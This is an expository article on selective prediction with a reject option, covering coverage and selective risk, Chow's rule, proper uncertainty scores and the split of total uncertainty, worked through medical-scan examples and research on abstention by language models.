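# Selective prediction with a reject option based on total predictive uncertainty

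## What it means for a model to abstain

In selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option, a machine learning model may abstain, which means it returns no prediction for some inputs. It answers fewer inputs in order to make fewer mistakes on those it does answer. Most selective predictors compute a number for each input that measures the model's uncertainty, and abstain when that number exceeds a threshold.

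Suppose a hospital runs a classifier that labels each chest scan "tumour" or "clear". The hospital accepts some of these labels and passes the remaining scans to a doctor. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, a paper on medical software, presents this arrangement as a middle ground between unsupervised use and constant oversight. When the paper appeared, US regulators had approved only a few such programs for use without human supervision, all in low-risk settings, and clinicians had to oversee every use of the others.

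The model only abstains, and the hospital then passes the scan on. The word "defer" is best kept for cases where someone else decides after the model abstains.

### Coverage, selective risk and the threshold

Formally, a selective classifier is a pair of functions $(f, g)$. The classifier $f$ assigns a label $f(x)$ to each scan $x$. The selection function $g(x)$ is 1 if the model accepts the scan and 0 if it rejects it. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures the harm of predicting $f(x)$ when the true label is $y$. The simplest is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. It is crude for a hospital because it treats a missed tumour the same as a false alarm, but it turns every risk into an error rate and keeps the arithmetic simple.

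El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a pair by two averages over the distribution of inputs and labels. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model accepts, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs:

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\phi}.$$

These expectations are not known exactly, so in practice one estimates them from a test set. Suppose the hospital has 100 scans with confirmed diagnoses, and the model accepts 80 of them and gets 4 of the 80 wrong. Coverage is 80/100 = 0.8 and selective risk is 4/80 = 0.05. Suppose also that the classifier would get 10 wrong if it had to label all 100. Rejection then lowers the error rate from 0.1 to 0.05, because the 20 rejected scans contain 6 of the 10 errors. If the hospital instead picked 20 scans at random for the doctor,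 it could expect 2 errors among them and 8 among the other 80, which would leave the error rate at 0.1.

Neither coverage nor selective risk means much without the other. A selection function that accepts only the easiest scan in the hundred will probably have a selective risk of zero, but it is useless because the doctor still has to read the other 99. Selective risk also excludes the doctor's errors. If the doctor misreads 3 of the 20 rejected scans, selective risk is still 0.05, so a hospital that wants the total number of errors across all 100 scans has to add those 3.

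That leaves the question of where $g$ comes from. Some networks learn a selection function during training, and Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compare several of them. The more common route is to take a confidence score $\kappa(x)$, a number that is higher when the model is surer, and to set a threshold $\tau$:

$$g(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \kappa(x) \ge \tau, \qquad g(x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

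The most popular score for neural classifiers is the softmax response, which is the largest number output by the network's last layer, the softmax. This layer outputs one positive number per label, and the numbers add up to 1. If a scan gets 0.93 for "tumour" and 0.07 for "clear", the label is "tumour" and the score is 0.93. The model accepts the scan if the threshold is 0.85 and abstains if it is 0.95. Raising the threshold can only lower coverage. It is also meant to lower selective risk, but that depends on whether the scans the classifier gets wrong have low scores.

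At a fixed coverage, only the order of the scores matters. A hospital that wants a coverage of 0.8 rejects the lowest-scoring fifth of its scans, and it would reject the same scans if every score were squared. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use this point to defend the softmax response against other researchers' objection to reading softmax outputs as probabilities. They reply that a coherent ranking is enough for abstaining.

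### Averaging over several models

A single network's softmax response has an obvious weakness. The network is one of many that fit the training scans about equally well, and another of them might give quite different probabilities for the same new scan. Bayesian statistics handles this by averaging over all the models that are still plausible after training. Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data and $w$ for the weights of a network. The average is the posterior predictive distribution, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, write as

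$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m),$$

with the sum on the right added here for the case of an ensemble. Under the integral, the first factor is the label probability from one particular network, and the second, the posterior, is the weight which that network deserves in the light of the training data. For all but the simplest networks the integral is out of reach. An ensemble is a common stand-in: the hospital trains $M$ networks from different random starting points and takes the plain average of their probabilities. It is a rough one, since a handful of networks is a thin sample of all the plausible ones.

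Here are the probabilities of "tumour" that five networks might give for two scans.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Scan B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The ensemble labels both scans "tumour", each with an averaged probability of 0.6. Total uncertainty is the model's own estimate of the expected loss of its prediction, computed from the averaged distribution. Under 0/1 loss, it is one minus the largest averaged probability, so it is 0.4 for both scans. A threshold on total uncertainty therefore accepts both scans or rejects both. The definition also applies to other losses. If the model estimated the diameter of a tumour under squared loss, total uncertainty would be the variance of the predictive distribution, as in the running example in *Epistemic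 Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025).

The reasons for doubt are different, though. For scan A, the networks make similar, uncertain predictions. The scan might show a shadow that turns out to be a tumour in six patients out of ten, and more training data would not change that. For scan B, each network makes a fairly confident prediction, but the predictions conflict, perhaps because the training set held few scans of this kind. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of total uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the true label probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is the rest, which comes from not knowing them. For scan A, the whole 0.4 is aleatoric. For scan B, the best label would be wrong with probability 0.10 if one of the first three networks were right, and with probability 0.15 if one of the last two were right. The average over the five networks, 0.12, is the aleatoric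 part, and the other 0.28 is epistemic.

Whether a model abstains can depend on which probabilities are averaged. Pugnana and colleagues describe an ensemble score that averages each network's largest probability. For scan B this gives (3 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.85)/5 = 0.88, while averaging the probabilities for each label first and then taking the largest gives only 0.6. The first score ignores the networks' disagreement about the label, and it equals one minus the aleatoric part. With a threshold of 0.7, the hospital would accept scan B under the first score and send it to the doctor under the second.

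The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the numbers make it look. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the class of models and the features they use. If the hospital also gave the model each patient's earlier scans, some shadows like the one in scan A might become clear, and uncertainty that had looked irreducible would shrink.

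### The estimated risk and the real one

The model's estimates of all three uncertainties may be wrong. Suppose 35% of patients whose scans look like scan B actually have a tumour. The label "tumour" is then wrong 65% of the time. This error rate is the true conditional risk, which is the expected loss of the model's prediction at one input under the real distribution of labels given that input. The best possible label is "clear", which is wrong 35% of the time. The regret is the difference between these two error rates.

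| Scan B, 0/1 loss | Model's estimate | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of the label "tumour" | 0.40 (total uncertainty) | 0.65 (true conditional risk) |
| Expected loss of the best label | 0.12 (aleatoric uncertainty) | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.28 (epistemic uncertainty) | 0.30 (regret) |

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. The right-hand column gives the values under the distribution that generates the data. The left-hand column gives what a learner who does not know that distribution can compute by taking expectations over the posterior. In this made-up example, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is nearly right but the estimate of total uncertainty is far too low, so an accurate estimate in one row does not imply that the others are accurate.

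The hospital never sees the percentages in the right-hand column, because each scan comes with only one confirmed diagnosis, which is a single draw from that distribution. For photographs, Paplhám and colleagues use datasets in which many people labelled every image, and they treat the spread of those labels as the reference distribution. This is a reasonable but imperfect substitute, because how often people disagree about an image need not match the true probability of each label.

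### From printed characters to language models

The idea of abstaining comes from work on machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow applied statistical decision theory to recognising characters blurred by worn type or by noise in the device. The method assigns a weight to the consequences of each decision and minimises the expected total, or minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. Both papers assume complete knowledge of the underlying distribution, as El-Yaniv and Wiener point out, but no hospital has this knowledge. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed that Chow's rule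 no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated label probabilities contain errors.

El-Yaniv and Wiener introduced the term "selective classification" and studied which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve from a finite sample. They worked mainly on the noise-free case, where some classifier in the set being considered labels everything correctly. In that case, a learner can guarantee zero errors by keeping every classifier that fits the training data and accepting an input only if all of them agree on it. If the set is finite, the share of inputs the learner rejects falls in proportion to one over the number of training examples. If the set is infinite, as with linear classifiers, there are distributions on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject every input.

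They add that thresholding soft classification values, the usual heuristic, does not produce this optimal rule. A common form of that heuristic scores an input by its distance from a single linear classifier's decision boundary. But if we average over classifiers and every one that fits the data keeps positive weight, the total uncertainty of the average is zero exactly where they all agree, so a threshold at zero recovers the optimal rule.

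In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective prediction to deep networks. They compared the softmax response with a score from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with the softmax response and more than 20% with the dropout score. The two scores did about equally well on two smaller image collections. Variation between runs is closer to epistemic than to total uncertainty, so the ImageNet result is an early hint that disagreement between runs alone can be a poor guide to error, though it rests on one approximation and one dataset.

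Language models are the newest setting, and a difficult one, because answers vary in length and many wordings can mean the same thing. One wording may have a low probability only because there are many other ways to say it. One approach that Gillis and Trappenberg review is to sample several answers, group those that entail one another, and compute the uncertainty over the groups; a system can then abstain when the answers have many different meanings. They describe this literature as fast-growing and still largely heuristic.

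### The question about calibrated uncertainty

Let $r(x)$ be the true conditional risk at scan $x$ and $u(x)$ the model's total uncertainty. If the hospital knew $r(x)$, it would minimize selective risk at a given coverage by accepting the scans with the lowest $r(x)$. But it only has $u(x)$, and it can readily check at most whether $u$ is calibrated, meaning that among the scans with total uncertainty $t$, a fraction $t$ of the labels is wrong.

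Calibration is a weaker property than $u(x) = r(x)$, because it only constrains the average risk of scans with the same uncertainty. Suppose 100 scans all have a total uncertainty of 0.1, but half have a true conditional risk of 0 and the other half a risk of 0.2. The expected number of errors is 10, as calibration requires, yet a threshold on $u$ has to accept or reject all 100. If total uncertainty is calibrated, does accepting the scans with $u(x) \le \tau$ give the lowest selective risk that any selection function with the same coverage can reach? If not, what else has to hold?

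## Chow's rule and its variants with an error or coverage target

If the hospital knew the true probability of each label for every scan, it could use Chow's rule to determine exactly when the model should abstain. Any score from a learned model is at best a substitute for the quantity that this rule uses.

The hospital has to supply one more number, the cost $c$ of a rejection, on the same scale as the loss. Under 0/1 loss an error costs 1, so $c = 0.2$ means that the hospital would have a doctor read five extra scans to prevent one error. The expected cost per scan is

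$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,g(x)\,r(x) + (1 - g(x))\,c\,\big],$$

where $g(x)$ is the selection function and $r(x)$ the true conditional risk, as before. The decision on one scan does not affect the cost of any other, so the hospital can minimise this average one scan at a time. A scan costs $r(x)$ on average if the model predicts and $c$ if it abstains. The model should therefore predict when $r(x) < c$ and abstain when $r(x) > c$. If the two are equal, it makes no difference.

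The risk $r(x)$ also depends on which label the model would give. The Bayes classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss at every input, which makes $r(x)$ as small as possible. Under 0/1 loss the expected loss of a label is one minus its probability, so the Bayes classifier picks the most probable label, and the rule becomes

$$\text{predict only if } \max_y p(y \mid x) \ge 1 - c.$$

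With $c = 0.2$, the model should predict a label only if the largest probability is at least 0.8. If a scan shows a tumour with probability 0.93, the label "tumour" has an expected loss of 0.07, so the model should predict it. If the probability is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.4, twice the loss from rejecting, so the model should abstain.

With two labels, abstaining never lowers the expected loss if $c$ is 0.5 or more, because the more probable label is wrong at most half the time. With ten labels, the largest probability can be as low as 0.1, so abstaining can lower it for any $c$ below 0.9. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, keep $c$ below 0.5 for any number of labels, so the model never gives a label that is more likely to be wrong than right.

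*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) states the rule for any loss and any fixed classifier, not just 0/1 loss and the Bayes classifier, and proves it in the same way, input by input. One of the examples is log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. Its expected value is the entropy of the true label distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose the model gives a tumour probability of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.35. The entropy is 0.647 and the divergence is 0.127, so the expected loss is 0.774. If the loss for rejecting is 0.7, this model should abstain, while a model with the true probabilities would have an expected loss of 0.647 and should answer.

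### When some errors cost more than others

The rule also works when errors have unequal losses, as Chow (1957) allowed. Suppose the loss is 10 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a rejection. If the patient has the disease with probability $p$, the expected loss is $10p$ for the label "healthy" and $1 - p$ for the label "ill".

| Probability of disease | Expected loss of "healthy" | Expected loss of "ill" | Cost of rejection | Best decision |
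|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.50 | "healthy" |
| 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.50 | reject |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | reject |
| 0.52 | 5.20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | "ill" |

The label "healthy" has a lower expected loss than rejection when $10p < 0.5$, which means $p < 0.05$, and the label "ill" does when $1 - p < 0.5$, which means $p > 0.5$. The model should abstain when $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.5.

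A patient with $p = 0.06$ is healthy with probability 0.94, but the model should still abstain, because a 6% chance of an error that costs 10 has an expected cost of 0.6, which exceeds the rejection cost of 0.5. At $p = 0.52$ the largest probability is 0.52, and the model should answer "ill". No threshold on the largest probability can produce both decisions, since any threshold that accepts 0.52 also accepts 0.94. The model should instead compare the rejection cost with the expected loss of the best label, which equals one minus the largest probability only under 0/1 loss.

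Without a reject option, the best label switches from "healthy" to "ill" at $p = 1/11$, where both labels have an expected loss of 10/11, or about 0.91. That is the highest expected loss any patient can have under the best label, so rejection is never worthwhile if its loss is more than 0.91.

With two labels, the rule always reduces to two thresholds on $p$, here 0.05 and 0.5. Tortorella found such thresholds from the ROC curve, which plots the share of ill patients a classifier flags against the share of healthy patients it flags. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connected this approach with a generalisation of Chow's rule. The two are equivalent in theory, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which the ROC-based version did better on real data, where the probabilities are only estimates.

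A right answer can have a value too. If a right answer costs $w_c$, a wrong one $w_e$ and a rejection $w_r$, and the prediction is wrong with probability $e$, then predicting costs $(1 - e)\,w_c + e\,w_e$ on average. This is less than $w_r$ when

$$e < \frac{w_r - w_c}{w_e - w_c},$$

the ratio that Guan and colleagues give for Chow's threshold. Adding the same amount to all three costs leaves the ratio unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by the same positive number.

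### Knowing only the side of the threshold

Under 0/1 loss with $c = 0.2$, the model should answer "tumour" whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both exceed the threshold of $1 - c = 0.8$. Charoenphakdee and colleagues therefore apply Chow's rule without estimating probabilities. With two labels, they need only two ordinary classifiers that weight the two types of error unequally.

The hospital trains one classifier with a loss of 0.8 for each false alarm and 0.2 for each missed tumour. This classifier outputs "tumour" only when that label has the lower expected loss, which requires $0.8(1 - p) < 0.2p$, or $p > 0.8$. Swapping the two losses gives a second classifier that outputs "tumour" whenever $p$ exceeds 0.2. The model outputs the classifiers' label when they agree and abstains when they disagree, which happens when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8.

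With more labels, the method uses one classifier per label to test whether that label's probability exceeds 0.8. At most one test can be positive, and if none is, the model abstains.

This is attractive because deep networks often estimate probabilities badly. It also permits training losses from which one cannot recover probabilities, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues report that some of these help when the training labels are noisy. However, the training loss depends on $c$, so a hospital that changes $c$ must retrain the model. With good probability estimates, it would only have to move the threshold.

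### An error limit or a required coverage

A hospital may be unable to put a cost on rejections and still know that at most 5% of the model's labels may be wrong. Or it may know that its doctors have time for only a fifth of the scans. With coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$ as before, these requirements lead to two optimisation problems:

$$\max \phi \ \text{ subject to } R \le \lambda \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min R \ \text{ subject to } \phi \ge \omega.$$

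Here $\lambda$ is the error limit and $\omega$ is the required coverage. Pietraszek posed both problems in 2005 for two labels and a particular class of rejection strategies. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) removed these restrictions in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*. They call the problems the bounded-improvement model and the bounded-abstention model, and prove that both have the same kind of solution as Chow's cost-based problem, namely the Bayes classifier with a threshold on conditional risk.

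A short calculation shows why the three are so close. The expected cost in Chow's problem is

$$\phi R + (1 - \phi)\,c = c - \phi\,(c - R),$$

so minimising the cost means making $\phi\,(c - R)$ as large as possible. Among selection functions with the same coverage, the best is the one with the lowest selective risk. Among those with the same selective risk, if it is below $c$, the best is the one with the highest coverage. So if Chow's rule reaches a certain coverage and risk for some $c$, no other selection function can have a lower risk at that coverage, or a higher coverage at that risk.

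Suppose the hospital has 100 scans in four groups and knows the conditional risk in each group. The last two columns assume that the model accepts the group and all easier ones.

| Group | Scans | True conditional risk | Expected errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Easy | 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.021 |
| Doubtful | 20 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.061 |
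| Hard | 10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.095 |

With an error limit of 0.05, the 70 easiest scans are allowed 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 expected errors. They contain 1.5, which leaves room for 2 more. Each doubtful scan adds 0.2 expected errors and raises the allowance by 0.05, so it uses 0.15 of that room. On average, 2/0.15 = 13.3 of the 20 doubtful scans fit. The best selection function therefore accepts each doubtful scan with probability 2/3 and reaches a coverage of 0.833.

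The threshold on conditional risk is 0.2 here, four times the error limit. The limit applies to the average over all accepted scans, so the low risk of the easy scans offsets the higher risk of the doubtful ones. A hospital that set the threshold equal to its limit of 0.05 would accept only 70 scans and have a selective risk of 0.021, so its doctors would read 13 more scans than necessary.

If the hospital instead requires a coverage of 0.8, the model must accept 10 of the 20 doubtful scans, so it accepts each with probability 1/2. The selective risk is then 3.5/80 = 0.044, and the threshold is again 0.2. In Chow's version with $c = 0.2$, accepting none of the doubtful scans gives a loss of 1.5 + 30 × 0.2 = 7.5, and accepting all of them gives 5.5 + 10 × 0.2 = 7.5, so accepting any share of them gives the same loss.

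In all three versions, the acceptance probability has the form

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x) < \alpha, \\ \nu & \text{if } r(x) = \alpha, \\ 0 & \text{if } r(x) > \alpha. \end{cases}$$

In Chow's version, $\alpha$ equals $c$ and $\nu$ can be any value between 0 and 1. With an error limit or a required coverage, $\alpha$ and $\nu$ also depend on how the risks are distributed over the inputs.

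Randomising is necessary only when many inputs have exactly the threshold risk. If the risks vary continuously, the boundary has probability zero and $\nu$ does not matter. Even with ties, the conditions that Franc and colleagues derive fix only the share of boundary inputs accepted. The hospital could accept the tied scans in order of arrival until it reaches that share. A random draw is unavoidable only if the model cannot distinguish the tied scans. A hospital might prefer to reject the whole group and settle for a coverage of 0.7, because it would struggle to explain to two patients with the same risk why only one saw a doctor.

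Franc and colleagues also show that the same kind of selection function is optimal for a classifier other than the Bayes classifier, where $r(x)$ is now the risk of the labels that this classifier gives. This matters because a hospital usually buys or trains a classifier first and adds the reject option later.

### Scores that keep the right order

Since only the order of the scores matters at a fixed coverage, Franc and colleagues define a proper uncertainty score as any function $s$ that preserves the order of $r(x)$, so that for every pair of inputs

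$$r(x) < r(x') \ \Rightarrow\ s(x) < s(x').$$

A threshold on such a score, at the right value, selects the same inputs as a threshold on $r(x)$. The score $s$ must not give the same value to inputs with different risks, but it may give different values to inputs with equal risk. This can help, because a threshold on $s$ can then split a tied group like the doubtful scans without a random draw.

Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for an uncertainty score to be proper. In the earlier example of 100 scans with the same total uncertainty but two different true risks, total uncertainty is calibrated but not proper. The score $r(x)^2$ is proper but not calibrated, and it still gives the lowest possible selective risk at every coverage. With unequal error costs, one minus the largest probability may fail to be proper. In the disease example, it is lower for the patient with $p = 0.06$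 than for the one with $p = 0.52$ (0.06 versus 0.48), but the first patient's conditional risk is higher (0.60 versus 0.48).

The hospital cannot set the threshold from the order of the scans alone. If it requires a coverage of 0.8, it can take a large sample of unlabelled scans and set the threshold to accept the 80% with the lowest scores. To meet an error limit, it also needs labelled scans, and a finite sample leaves some doubt about the error rate. For Chow's rule, it must know which score corresponds to a risk of $c$. If the score is $r(x)^2$ and $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.04, but the hospital could not work this out if it knew only that the score was proper.

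One way to learn a proper score is to record a trained classifier's losses on labelled examples and fit a function to them by least squares. Franc and colleagues prove that this method recovers a proper score in the limit of infinite data. Their result gives little information about how well the learned score orders cases when only a few thousand scans are available.

### Penalties for wrong answers from language models

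Chow's rule also applies to tests for language models, with points in place of losses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make up answers partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", which in Chow's terms gives a rejection the same loss as an error. A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

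They propose that the test should state a threshold $t$ in the prompt, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and subtract $t/(1 - t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer is right with probability $q$, the expected score for answering is

$$q - (1 - q)\,\frac{t}{1 - t} = \frac{q - t}{1 - t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q > t$. The penalty is 1 point for $t = 0.5$, 3 points for $t = 0.75$ and 9 points for $t = 0.9$. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) Putting these points into the ratio for Chow's threshold, with a right answer as a cost of −1, gives $1 - t$. So a test with $t = 0.8$ and a penalty of 4 points calls for the same decisions as 0/1 loss with $c = 0.2$.

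In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up article in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that a test can create the same incentive without penalties by giving $t$ points for abstaining. They told four frontier models of the time about this scoring and asked them 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often when $t$ was higher. But at the thresholds that correspond to penalties of 3 and 9 points, they still answered many questions on which their chance of being right was below the threshold. As a result, all four had negative scores on the penalty scale, where abstaining on every question would have given them zero.

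The article also reports a test of a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. The safeguard lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring, because it also prevented some right answers, but it raised every model's score under scoring with a stated penalty. This supports the argument about incentives, although it does not show that developers would change their models if the tests changed.

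Training a model to follow a stated threshold has proved difficult. Wu and colleagues trained a model with these rewards and randomly chosen thresholds, but its error rate hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm, which samples several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that out of eight responses six abstain and two are wrong. After the division, each wrong answer counts as −1.73, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty encodes the threshold, but it cancels out unless the group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and few groups did.

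He and colleagues leave out the division. They also multiply all the rewards by a factor that shrinks as the threshold approaches 1, so that huge penalties do not destabilise training. The factor is positive, so it does not affect whether answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased their smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. The threshold clearly affects how often the model abstains, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.9 is still well short of 90%.

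He and colleagues point out that a model that knew $q$ and followed the rule exactly would have an accuracy of at least $t$, because its accuracy would be an average of probabilities that all exceed $t$. Usually it would be a good deal higher, for the same reason that the hospital with a threshold of 0.05 had a selective risk of only 0.021. The penalty scheme is therefore a cautious way to reach a given accuracy. Someone who wants as many answers as possible, with 95% of them right, should set $t$ below 0.95. If the questions were as hard as the 100 scans, the best value would be 0.8.

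### What if nobody can state the cost?

The usual objection to Chow's version is that nobody knows $c$. Franc and colleagues note that errors and rejections may have different physical units. For example, a missed tumour harms a patient, while a rejection takes ten minutes of a doctor's time, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. For language models, Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to set penalties by real-world harm, since the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the prompt states them. Stating the threshold makes the test fair, but it does not help a user decide which threshold to ask for.

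Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, say instead that a cost is easier to provide than a rejection rate. They offer no evidence for this, and it probably depends on the setting. A shop that pays a fixed fee for each manual check and a fixed refund for each mistake can calculate the relative cost of rejection by dividing the fee by the refund. A hospital with two doctors on duty is more likely to know how many scans they can read.

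Cheng and colleagues also let the cost of rejection vary between inputs, which a single limit on errors or rejections cannot express. For the model that estimates a tumour's diameter, the risk of the best prediction, $r(x)$, is the variance, so the model should abstain when the variance exceeds the rejection cost $c(x)$. A rejection might cost 4 mm² by day and 16 mm² at night, when the only doctor is busy with emergencies. If the variance is 9 mm², the model should then abstain by day and answer at night. Inputs should therefore be ranked by $r(x) - c(x)$, and a proper uncertainty score for $r(x)$ alone is no longer enough.

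With an error limit or a required coverage, the hospital doesn't have to decide how bad a rejection is compared with an error. It still has to decide how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm, because selective risk is an average of losses. Experiments by Guan and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. One of their datasets, on abalone, had 335 positive and 3,842 negative cases. A method that capped the overall rejection rate at 30% and gave both kinds of error equal weight rejected 73% of the positive cases and 27% of the negative ones. When a false alarm counted half as much as a missed positive, it rejected 42% and 29%. Their own method, which caps the rejection rate for each class separately, rejected 28% and 29%. Separate caps give the hospital control over both classes, but the model may then accept some cases that are riskier than ones it rejects.

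With an error or coverage target, the threshold also depends on which other inputs the model receives. If 100 very easy scans are added to the 100 in the table, Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$ makes the same decisions on the original scans. With an error limit of 0.05, the new scans lower the average error so much that the model can accept all the doubtful scans and, on average, between eight and nine of the ten hard ones, even though it has a 0.4 probability of getting each hard scan wrong. With a required coverage of 0.8, the model accepts the 150 very easy scans and 10 easy ones, and the doctors now have to read the other 10 easy scans, whose risk is only 0.05. The threshold stays at 0.2 under Chow's rule, rises to 0.4 with the error limit and falls to 0.05 with the required coverage. A patient with a hard scan could reasonably object that the number of healthy people who came in that day should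 not decide whether a doctor looks at it.

A hospital that prefers a target can still check what value of $c$ the target implies. For the original 100 scans, a required coverage of 0.8 puts the threshold at 0.2, so rejecting five more doubtful scans would prevent one error on average. If the doctors are willing to read up to ten more scans to prevent one error, their $c$ is 0.1, and the hospital should lower the required coverage to 0.7.

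## Why a learned model should threshold total uncertainty

Chow's rule compares the rejection cost $c$ with the true conditional risk $r(x)$, which the hospital doesn't know. After training, the hospital has only the posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ over networks. It can treat uncertainty about which network is right the same way as uncertainty about the label, and average over both.

Suppose for a moment that the network with weights $w$ gives the true probabilities. The label $a$ then has an expected loss of $\sum_y p(y \mid x, w)\,\ell(a, y)$. Averaging this over the posterior gives

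$$\sum_w p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \sum_y p(y \mid x, w)\,\ell(a, y) \;=\; \sum_y \Big[\sum_w p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, p(y \mid x, w)\Big]\,\ell(a, y) \;=\; \sum_y p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\,\ell(a, y).$$

The first step only changes the order of the sums. (For real networks, an integral replaces the sum over $w$.) The bracket is the posterior predictive distribution, so the best label is the one with the lowest expected loss under that distribution. That lowest loss is the total uncertainty:

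$$u(x) = \min_a \sum_y p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\,\ell(a, y).$$

The loss for rejecting is $c$ whichever network is right, so averaging over networks leaves it unchanged. The model should therefore predict when $u(x) \le c$ and abstain when $u(x) > c$. This is Chow's rule with $u(x)$ in place of $r(x)$, and Franc and Paplham call it the Bayesian reject-option predictor. It minimises the average loss over everything the hospital is unsure of: the true network, the training set, the next scan and its label. That average depends on the prior, and another rule may do better in a particular situation that the prior describes.

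### Why only the averaged probabilities matter

The individual networks no longer appear in the rule, so a threshold on total uncertainty had to treat scans A and B alike, even though the networks disagreed only about B.

In *Higher Order Probabilities*, written in the 1980s, Kyburg (2013) used the same exchange of sums to argue that probabilities of probabilities add nothing to a decision. In one example, a gambler can bet at even money that the tenth roll of a possibly loaded die will be a two, or abstain. Suppose the gambler thinks the die shows a two either 90% or 20% of the time, with each equally likely. The average is 55%, so a £1 bet has an expected gain of £0.10, the same as if the gambler knew that the die showed a two 55% of the time. The payoff depends on the tenth roll, so the long-run frequency matters only through its effect on the probability of a two on that roll. Likewise,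 the hospital's loss depends on whether this patient has a tumour.

Kyburg accepts that averaging can lose information. The gambler with two theories about the die would change the 55% a lot after seeing three twos in a row, while the other gambler would not change it at all. This difference matters for later bets but not for the present one.

When rejecting has a fixed loss $c$, it is simply one more action, with the same loss under every network, so the source of the uncertainty is irrelevant to the choice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman seem to disagree in their well-known survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019). They grant that the source may be irrelevant when an agent has to make a prediction, but they make exceptions for the reject option and for active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs people should label. Their objection holds when abstaining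 also changes what the hospital will know later. Gaining such knowledge is the purpose of active learning, and it can also happen when a scan is rejected.

### How total uncertainty splits

As with scan B, the aleatoric part is the expected loss that would remain if the hospital learned which network was correct before choosing a label. The epistemic part is the expected reduction in loss from learning this.

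Write $p_w$ for the label probabilities from network $w$, $\bar p$ for their posterior average, and $\mathbb{E}_w$ for an average over the posterior. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive the split for several losses, including these two:

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 loss | $1 - \max_y \bar p(y)$ | $\mathbb{E}_w[1 - \max_y p_w(y)]$ | $\mathbb{E}_w[\max_y p_w(y)] - \max_y \bar p(y)$ |
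| Log-loss | $H(\bar p)$ | $\mathbb{E}_w[H(p_w)]$ | $\mathbb{E}_w[\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\Vert\, \bar p)]$ |

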